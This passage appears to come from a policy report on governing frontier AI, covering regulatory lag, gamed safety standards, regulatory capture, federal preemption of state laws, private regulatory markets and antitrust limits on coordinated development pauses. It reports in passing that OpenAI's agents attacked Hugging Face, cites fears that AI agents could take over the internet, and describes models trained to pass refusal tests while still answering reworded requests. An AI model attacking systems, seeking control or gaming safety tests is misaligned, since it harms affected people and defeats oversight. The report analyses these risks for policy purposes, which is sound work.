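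This is a better argument for starting with disclosure rules than for leaving AI unregulated. Relying on liability instead would not solve the problem, because courts and insurers also depend on information that developers hold. A regulator can at least demand that information before anyone is hurt.

### Rules that arrive late

Bova and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma: governments know too little about a new technology's dangers to regulate it well, but if they wait until they know more, the technology will be so entrenched that it is hard to change.

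The Hugging Face attack happened less than seven months after California's SB 53 took effect, and it fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. Governments can also withdraw rules before they have much effect. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of certain powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and President Trump rescinded the order 15 months later. International rules can also take a long time to agree on. Regulators from several countries began trying to harmonise their rules for medical devices in 1992, and according to Hadfield and Clark they had failed after 20 years.

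A rule that comes too late can do harm as well as help too little. If it requires developers to test for last year's dangers, compliance leaves them with less time and fewer people to work on this year's.

Legislators can reduce the delay by setting the goal in law and letting an agency update the details, as New York has done. The agency can then respond faster, but can also loosen the rules faster when companies or politicians press it to.

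### Meeting the measure instead of the goal

Precise rules are easier to enforce, but they give companies a target that may differ from safety. China has some of the most precise rules. Hadfield and Clark describe a 2024 Chinese technical standard that requires a developer to keep at least 500 test questions its model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. When tested on a sample, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. A developer could train its model on similar questions until it passed, but the model might still answer the same forbidden requests when they were worded differently. Hadfield and Clark note that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of models is unknown.

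Volkswagen did something similar with emissions tests. In about 11 million diesel cars, it installed software that recognised when a test was under way and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

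A company can also obey a rule honestly and still neglect whatever the rule leaves out. If a law requires tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, a developer in a close race has a reason to move staff from work on other dangers to those tests. There is little evidence yet on how often AI developers do this. Regulators can reduce this incentive by using tests that developers have not seen, changing them often and checking how models behave after release.

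### Do compliance costs protect the largest developers?

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.04% of it, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

This is one form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Capture can happen without bribery. The causes Hadfield and Clark list are campaign donations, lobbying, professional networks that officials share with the industry, and officials' dependence on companies for information.

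Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that rules can favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, sites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had faded by the end of the year.

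AI laws can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies from most duties, as California's does, though this also exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would vary its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Compliance is a minor expense for any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

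Even if rules keep some companies out, the race would not necessarily become more dangerous. In most race models, having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to cut safety, although customers may pay higher prices. Regulatory capture is more harmful to safety when it leads officials to overlook violations, because a careful company can no longer count on its rivals to obey the rules.

A large developer's support for a rule does not prove capture. As the worked example of penalties showed, a company can gain from a penalty for its own carelessness if its rivals face the same one. Capture is a more likely explanation when the rule burdens its supporters only slightly and their competitors heavily.

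### Moving to places with weaker rules

A company must follow the rules of the places where it sells, even if it moves its headquarters. Rules on training and internal research are easier to escape, because a developer can move that work without giving up customers. California's proposed cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research might therefore push some of that research into other states.

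Governments may also weaken their own laws under pressure. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires giving people notice (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

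The known pressure on Colorado came from lawsuits, not from companies leaving the state. States have also copied one another's stricter rules, as New York and Illinois did with California's frontier AI law.

### Would domestic rules hand the lead to China?

Safety rules would put China ahead in AI only if they delayed American developers by more than the length of the American lead and Chinese developers did not slow down.

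Estimates of the US lead over China vary. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These figures may be compatible, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

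There is little sign that safety rules caused these changes. California's law was in force throughout 2026, while the gap narrowed and then, according to Ahmed, was at risk of widening. Ahmed attributes China's difficulties to export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bloomberg Intelligence said Chinese companies were catching up because they used computing power more efficiently.

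How much a rule would burden a developer depends on what it requires. Disclosure takes staff time but need not delay a model. If a safety test takes a month and the developer works on its next model in the meantime, each release comes a month later, but the delays do not accumulate. A nine-month lead would shrink to eight months, and a lead of only a few weeks might disappear.

A rule that slows development itself could cause a much longer delay. The common pace in Gan's model added 51 months to development. If American developers alone slowed down that much, the delay would far exceed any of these estimates of their lead. The argument about China is therefore a weak objection to disclosure and short tests, but a strong one to a long slowdown that China does not join.

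China regulates its own developers. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with the government. Hadfield and Clark argue that these rules contradict the idea that China leaves AI unregulated. They also report that Chinese law requires companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation, which lets the state observe their work directly.

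But much of this regulation is about political control, discrimination and misinformation. It gives American developers little assurance that their Chinese competitors are testing whether their models could escape human control or help people with weapons. Some observers even see China's approach as an effort to appease the industry that gives the public few real protections.

American rules also have limited reach over Chinese models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which a researcher interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) called the best open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it without dealing with Moonshot, so barring the company from the US market would not keep the model out.

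### The federal effort to override state AI laws

The White House and some members of Congress want one national standard to replace different state rules. A single standard would reduce compliance costs and could cover every American developer. But a weak standard could remove state protections and provide little to replace them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July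 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it.

EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast noted in late November that none of these moves was a statute. The state frontier laws remain in place, and states are still suing developers. California sued OpenAI on 15 November for allegedly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

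Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The legal institute LawAI opposed the draft as written but said a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

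Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would create federal duties on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, and stop states from adding new obligations for developers in those areas. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In November, Trahan called for the federal rules to be a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which makes a federal floor more likely, though Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive. With a floor, courts or officials would have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state requires a longer test but a weaker audit.

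Uncertainty about whether state laws will survive can weaken them even while they remain in force. If developers in the earlier worked example see a 25% chance that Congress or a court will cancel the $2 billion expected penalty before anyone has to pay it, the expected penalty falls to $1.5 billion and the trust threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

### Private regulators that developers must hire

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets so that regulation can keep up with AI without letting companies set their own goals. A government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer must hire one of them. The private regulators design the tests, monitor their clients and can impose requirements or fines. The government checks their results and can revoke their licences.

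One example is the risk that terrorists could use a model to make biological weapons. The government would require high confidence that a model would not make this easier, even under state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. A group of experts would license testing companies against that standard and revise the standard as they learned more. The companies would compete to develop better and cheaper tests, and could offer salaries and take financial risks that a government agency could not.

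The system could also work across borders. A developer might hire a regulator licensed in both Canada and Japan and enter both markets by passing one set of tests. Each country would still set its own goals, so the United States and China would not have to agree on a common standard.

Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. The proposal would move some power away from developers, but it would also let them choose their regulators.

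#### How should the government pay private regulators?

Bova and colleagues tested two ways for a government to pay private regulators, using a version of Han and colleagues' race model. A private regulator can spend 1 unit on better detection, which raises its chance of catching a careless company from zero to 60%. Companies see how much their regulator has invested before they decide how careful to be.

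The government offers regulators 1.2 units per company. It can pay a bounty only when a regulator catches a careless company, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses a careless company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The table shows a regulator's profit, assuming that companies are careful only if their regulator has invested.

| Private regulator | Companies' response | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
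|---|---|---|---|
| Invests in detection | Careful | −1 | 0.2 |
| Does not invest | Careless | 0 | 0 |

Paying regulators a bounty for catching careless companies does not sustain regulation. Once a regulator has invested, its companies become careful, so it catches nobody and loses what it spent. A larger bounty does not help, because careful companies never trigger it. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulators.

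Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator keeps its pay when its companies are careful, so it profits from deterring carelessness. Many regulators invested, and carelessness became less common in the dilemma zone, where companies would all be better off if everyone was careful. Some carelessness remained because regulators sometimes grew lax once companies had become careful.

A government agency with the same 60% detection rate eliminated carelessness in the dilemma zone. But it also punished fast development when the risk was low, which greatly reduced welfare. Private regulators mostly stopped investing in those cases, because they could not deter carelessness and would often have lost their pay. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer regulatory markets when the level of risk is uncertain. They also found that excessive regulation matters much less when accidents cause large harm to outsiders,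 which suggests that the stricter government agency may be the better choice for catastrophic risks.

The vigilant incentive works only if the government discovers what private regulators miss. A lax regulator keeps its pay whenever the government overlooks a miss. With a payment of 1.2, investing is more profitable than being lax only if the government notices more than 83% of misses, and with a payment of 2, only if it notices more than 50%. Paying more can make up for weaker supervision, but it also encourages unnecessary regulation when the risk is low. Whatever it pays, the government still needs its own experts.

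#### What if developers choose the most lenient regulator?

The model assigns companies to regulators, whereas Hadfield and Clark would let developers choose and switch. In their plan, licensing keeps every regulator up to the required standard, so developers choose on cost and efficiency. If the government cannot reliably measure whether regulators meet that standard, developers can choose the most lenient one instead. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably. In the earlier liability example, skipping a safety test saved a developer $540 million, so the developer could afford to pay a lenient regulator a lot.

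Credit rating agencies show how private oversight can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Hadfield and Clark note that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for their errors.

The small number of frontier developers makes this harder to prevent. A private regulator with only two clients could lose half its income by being strict with one of them. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. They also argue that a government could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but there are only about as many frontier developers as there would be regulators.

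Governments could instead assign a regulator to each developer and pay the regulators from a common fund. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar reform with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, the environmental regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. For AI, assignment would reduce some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but private regulators could still compete for licences by showing that their tests find dangers that others miss.

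## May competing developers legally agree on safety standards or a slower pace?

Developers could agree to take more care without a regulator requiring it. Antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition, limits what they can agree on. In the United States, rivals can usually share safety research and test each other's models. But a promise to slow down together could be illegal, even if every company made it for safety reasons.

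### From a petition to a lawsuit

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). On 28 July employees of several developers published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

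Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he did not mean halting all training. He meant that developers should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. An extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

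1. Each developer admits outside evaluators to check whether it keeps its promises, as Anthropic has already committed to do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach a similar understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step requires rivals to agree with each other, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

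Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Officials reacted with hostility. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants AI companies to face more liability, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

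On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs pay for the companies' chatbots and argue that an agreement to improve the chatbots more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an injunction. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

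Stan points out that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, so a developer that publicly asks whether it may cooperate can give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

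The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. Welcoming a proposal to slow down is not obviously a commitment to do so, and Amodei's request for a waiver could equally mean he thought no agreement was possible without one. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more, because it concerns joint work. But that work is much easier to defend if it was about safety tests rather than the pace of development.

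No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet. The request for an exemption has fared badly. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators, and the administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

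### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only if there is an agreement. Two developers that independently decide to slow down do not break it, even if each is watching the other. Courts do not treat such parallel behaviour as an agreement, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. But an unwritten shared understanding can count as one.

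Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", which means a court asks only whether the companies made the agreement and ignores their reasons. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se because they almost always hurt buyers.

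If two developers jointly build a test for dangerous capabilities, a court would ask whether the cooperation helps competition more than it harms it. But the court may condemn an agreement between them not to release a new model before June without considering their reasons. A joint slowdown looks like a limit on output, since the companies agree to offer fewer or weaker models than competition would produce.

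In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court made an exception to the per se rule for limits on televised college football. It weighed the effects of the limits because sports teams must agree on some rules before they can offer any contest. Developers could argue that courts should also weigh the effects of safety pauses, because judges have no experience with them. They would find it harder to argue that AI cannot exist without such agreements, because they already sell competing models without them. The NCAA also lost once the Court had weighed the effects of its limits.

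The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue under antitrust law. Private plaintiffs bring most of the cases and can recover three times their losses. If developers agreed to a slowdown that made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 20 million people for a year, the subscribers would lose $480 million. The damages would be $1.44 billion, and a court could make any one of the developers pay the full amount.

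This legal risk makes cooperation less attractive. In the earlier example, a $2 billion expected penalty for carelessness produced a trust threshold of 50%. If developers that cooperated with each other also expected antitrust costs of $0.5 billion each, the threshold would rise to 67%. At $1 billion each, no amount of trust would make cooperation the better choice.

### Is safety a defence?

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

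Under the rule of reason, companies can defend an agreement by arguing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. This is a serious problem for AI developers, whose main reason for a joint slowdown is that competition pushes each of them to cut safety work. That closely resembles the argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers claimed that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

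Developers could still defend an agreement that makes competition work better. For example, a shared safety test helps customers compare models. But a pause that prevents a biological attack mostly protects people who are not customers, and a court that looks only at competition may be unable to count that benefit. Such externalities give developers much of their reason to cooperate, but they can also make cooperation harder to defend.

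Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't their customers. An engineer's client could at least weigh price against quality, whereas an AI customer has little reason to weigh risks to strangers. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer, so this distinction is incomplete. Felstead adds that a company's lawyers must first decide whether to risk years of litigation to find out how a court would rule.

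### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest?

The legal risk rises as cooperation moves from sharing knowledge to limiting what each company develops or sells. The ranking below applies Felstead's analysis to the main forms of cooperation.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Low | Including prices, customer data or release dates |
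| Running common tests or testing each other's models | Low | Access to unreleased models that reveals a rival's plans |
| Setting a common safety standard | Low to moderate | Using the standard to exclude competitors |
| Coordinating release dates or limits on access | High | A commitment to a shared timetable |
| Agreeing to a binding pause | Highest | Penalties for companies that resume work |

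Developers already cooperate in some of the ways that carry less legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, arranges for members to share safety information. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes plans for a centre through which companies would share intelligence about threats to AI security.

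An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. Developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, so that they could afford more testing, would be fixing prices. If one developer agreed to serve only businesses and another only consumers, to avoid duplicating safety work, they would be dividing the market. Both agreements would probably be illegal in themselves, whatever their benefits for safety.

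Uncertainty about antitrust law can also discourage cooperation that is legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes how this affects efforts against distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

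The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm is collaborations that never happen. This harm is hard to measure, and companies have other reasons to keep information from rivals. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

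Even a modest safety measure can carry a high legal risk if it involves coordinating release dates. A 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before its release. Suppose several developers would prefer to allow 90 days, but each fears losing two months to its rivals. They could all promise to allow 90 days, but that would be an agreement between competitors to release their products later.

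### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers pause when a model fails a safety test. Under their scheme, as Felstead describes it, testers would check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers stop work on similar models once they hear of the result. Work resumes after the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

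Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause.

In the voluntary version, developers make no commitment and only public pressure encourages them to stop. Without an agreement, the legal risk is small, but a careful developer has little reason to expect its rivals to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Its letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

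Developers could sign a contract that requires all of them to pause when one model fails. Each would then have more reason to trust the others, but a court might treat the contract as a plain agreement to limit output, which is illegal in itself.

In another version, each developer separately hires the same auditor instead of contracting directly with its rivals. The auditor tests every model and tells all its clients when to pause. This is easier to defend because an independent auditor applies objective tests. Still, when one developer's model fails a test, the others have to stop work too. US courts have also found conspiracies in which competitors coordinated through separate contracts with a common partner, so using an auditor would not guarantee protection.

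In the last version, the law requires developers to pause. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem disappears.

OpenAI's charter shows how a promise by one company can turn into an agreement. OpenAI pledges that if a careful, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But the other developer would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an illegal agreement to limit output.

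### Why enforcement makes a pause more exposed

A pause works best when developers know what triggers it, can check that their rivals have stopped, and can penalize any that haven't, which makes defecting less profitable. Felstead points out that the same features help prove an illegal agreement. A written trigger sets out the agreement's terms, inspection records show that the developers were monitoring one another, and penalties show that they meant the agreement to be binding.

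Cartels need ways to detect and punish cheating, because when companies agree to produce less so that prices rise, each can profit by secretly producing more. A court could therefore see a well-enforced pause in AI development as a cartel. A vague promise to be careful is safer legally, but it gives rivals little reason to change what they do.

Amodei's first step would partly avoid this problem. If each developer independently admits outside evaluators and lets them publish their findings, its rivals can see whether it is keeping its promises and decide for themselves whether to slow down. The legal risk would return if the evaluators passed confidential release plans between companies, or if the companies admitted evaluators only as part of a joint agreement.

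That visibility can be enough for cooperation in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would also need a penalty for defecting, and agreeing on one privately would increase their legal risk.

### Which legal route could protect cooperation?

The US government could make cooperation safer in several ways, from explaining how it interprets existing law to requiring a slowdown itself.

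| Route | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | None | Perhaps, but courts need not follow it |
| Business review letter | None | Perhaps, for one plan at a time |
| Research venture or standards body | Partial | No, under present law |
| Narrow exemption by statute | Yes, if the companies prove they qualify | Yes, if Congress includes pauses |
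| Legal mandate | Yes, for what the law requires | Yes |

#### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in late 2024. CEI, a free-market think tank, complains that they provided no replacement. In February 2026 the agencies began a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several organisations urged them to cover AI safety. By August they had issued nothing on the subject.

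The antitrust agencies could issue new guidance on which kinds of information developers may share, and on when a pause would be judged by its effects instead of being treated as illegal in itself. The agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a law. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the U.S. antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption 20 months later. Just Security argues that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but that it made the law far clearer.

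Developers can also ask the Justice Department about a specific plan, and it will reply with a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. The answer often takes months, which may be acceptable for a permanent testing programme but is too slow if researchers discover a danger and need to warn a rival immediately.

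The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked antitrust experts whether developers needed special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. One expert wanted review letters issued promptly to reassure companies and set limits. Another warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition, which would limit what guidance could achieve.

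#### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some joint work. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies, and those that notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the subscription example, this would reduce damages from $1.44 billion to $480 million.

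The act would suit a joint project to design safety tests. It is less useful for informal warnings between researchers, because it protects ventures only if they have a contract. It also excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of products, so it would probably not cover a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

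Standards bodies could help developers agree on how to test models. One expert in the Chamber's survey thought such a body might address safety concerns without a change in the law. However, the act's limit on damages protects the standards body, not the competing companies that take part in its work. A standard would also become much riskier legally if those companies used it to agree on when to release their models.

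#### A narrow exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers cooperation on dangers such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states and loss of human control over AI. It also covers cooperation on AI that improves itself in ways that create a substantial risk of these dangers.

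The bill would let companies share information and assistance on these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The companies would not need the department's approval.

The exemption would not prevent lawsuits, but it would give companies a defence that existing law may not. To use it, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that their exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving other purposes. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

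The proposal has not become law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Amodei's essay then drew far more attention to the idea, much of it hostile.

#### A legal mandate

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to stop or slow down when their models reach specified capabilities. Developers would then not need to make agreements with each other, and a regulator could check whether they complied. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

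A state can also restrict competition through its own laws without breaking the Sherman Act. If California passed SB 27, its bill to limit the pace of AI research, developers could obey those limits without conspiring. A law that merely allowed them to choose a pace together would protect them only if the state clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition and actively supervised their decisions.

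### The position in Europe

European competition law addresses a slowdown more directly than the Sherman Act does. Article 101, one of the EU's main competition rules, prohibits agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to develop AI more slowly fits that description closely.

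Companies can still try to justify such an agreement, even if a US court would treat it as illegal in itself. They must show that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A short delay to fix a known danger would have a better chance than an open-ended limit on progress.

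The EU may also count some benefits that US courts would ignore. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on environmental agreements, benefits to society can count in an agreement's favor if the consumers it harms largely belong to the group that benefits. Developers could argue by analogy that people who pay for AI would also be safer if a pause prevented a catastrophe. They would still have to show that the benefit to those consumers outweighed the harm from the delay, and no European court has tested this argument for AI.

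Joint research is easier to defend. A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many research agreements from the EU's competition rules, on the grounds that companies with complementary skills can make faster progress together. For competitors, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which the leading AI developers might well exceed. They could still argue that their project meets the general conditions for an exemption. The automatic exemption doesn't cover most agreements to limit output.

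In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by using it to do so. The Commission accepted some of their technical cooperation, such as their work on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, AI developers could design a common safety test but could not agree not to exceed the minimum score.

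European fines for illegal agreements can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to $5 billion for an unlawful agreement to pause, compared with a maximum of $1.5 billion for breaking its safety duties under the AI Act. The act gives developers a safer way to raise standards together, because its safety duties apply to all of them without a deal between rivals, but it does not set a common pace of development.

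### Would an exemption protect the public or a cartel?

Companies may have a commercial reason to slow down together even if AI is not dangerous. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year training new models and agree to halve that. Each saves $5 billion a year, and customers who have no better alternative keep paying for the old models. The developers could call this a safety measure, and an outsider might not be able to tell whether safety was the real reason.

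In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge. One expert in the Chamber's survey warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

Ferguson is suspicious of combining an exemption with new regulation. If the largest developers slow down, a newcomer can overtake them, so they have a reason to want rules that hold the newcomer back. But a sincere agreement on safety would need the same rules, because it would achieve little if a less careful company took the lead. Developers have asked for both an exemption and regulation, which is consistent with either motive. The terms of an exemption are a better guide to whether it would serve the public.

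To guard against abuse, the Schiff-Banks bill requires companies to prove their purpose, and its information-sharing provisions do not allow them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange information about costs. Just Security, whose authors advised the senators' offices on the bill, considers abuse highly unlikely.

However, the bill sets no maximum length for a joint delay. It also keeps the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn that an agreement exists. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers would have to judge whether the danger justified the delay, although the developers would hold most of the technical evidence. An expiry date, a public summary and an independent technical review would make it harder for companies to use the exemption to protect their profits.

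An antitrust exemption is harder to justify for ordinary safety work, because developers can already share research and incident reports at low legal risk, and clear guidance would probably remove much of the remaining doubt. The case is stronger when several developers discover the same danger and need to agree within days to delay their releases, because neither a review letter nor a new law would arrive in time.

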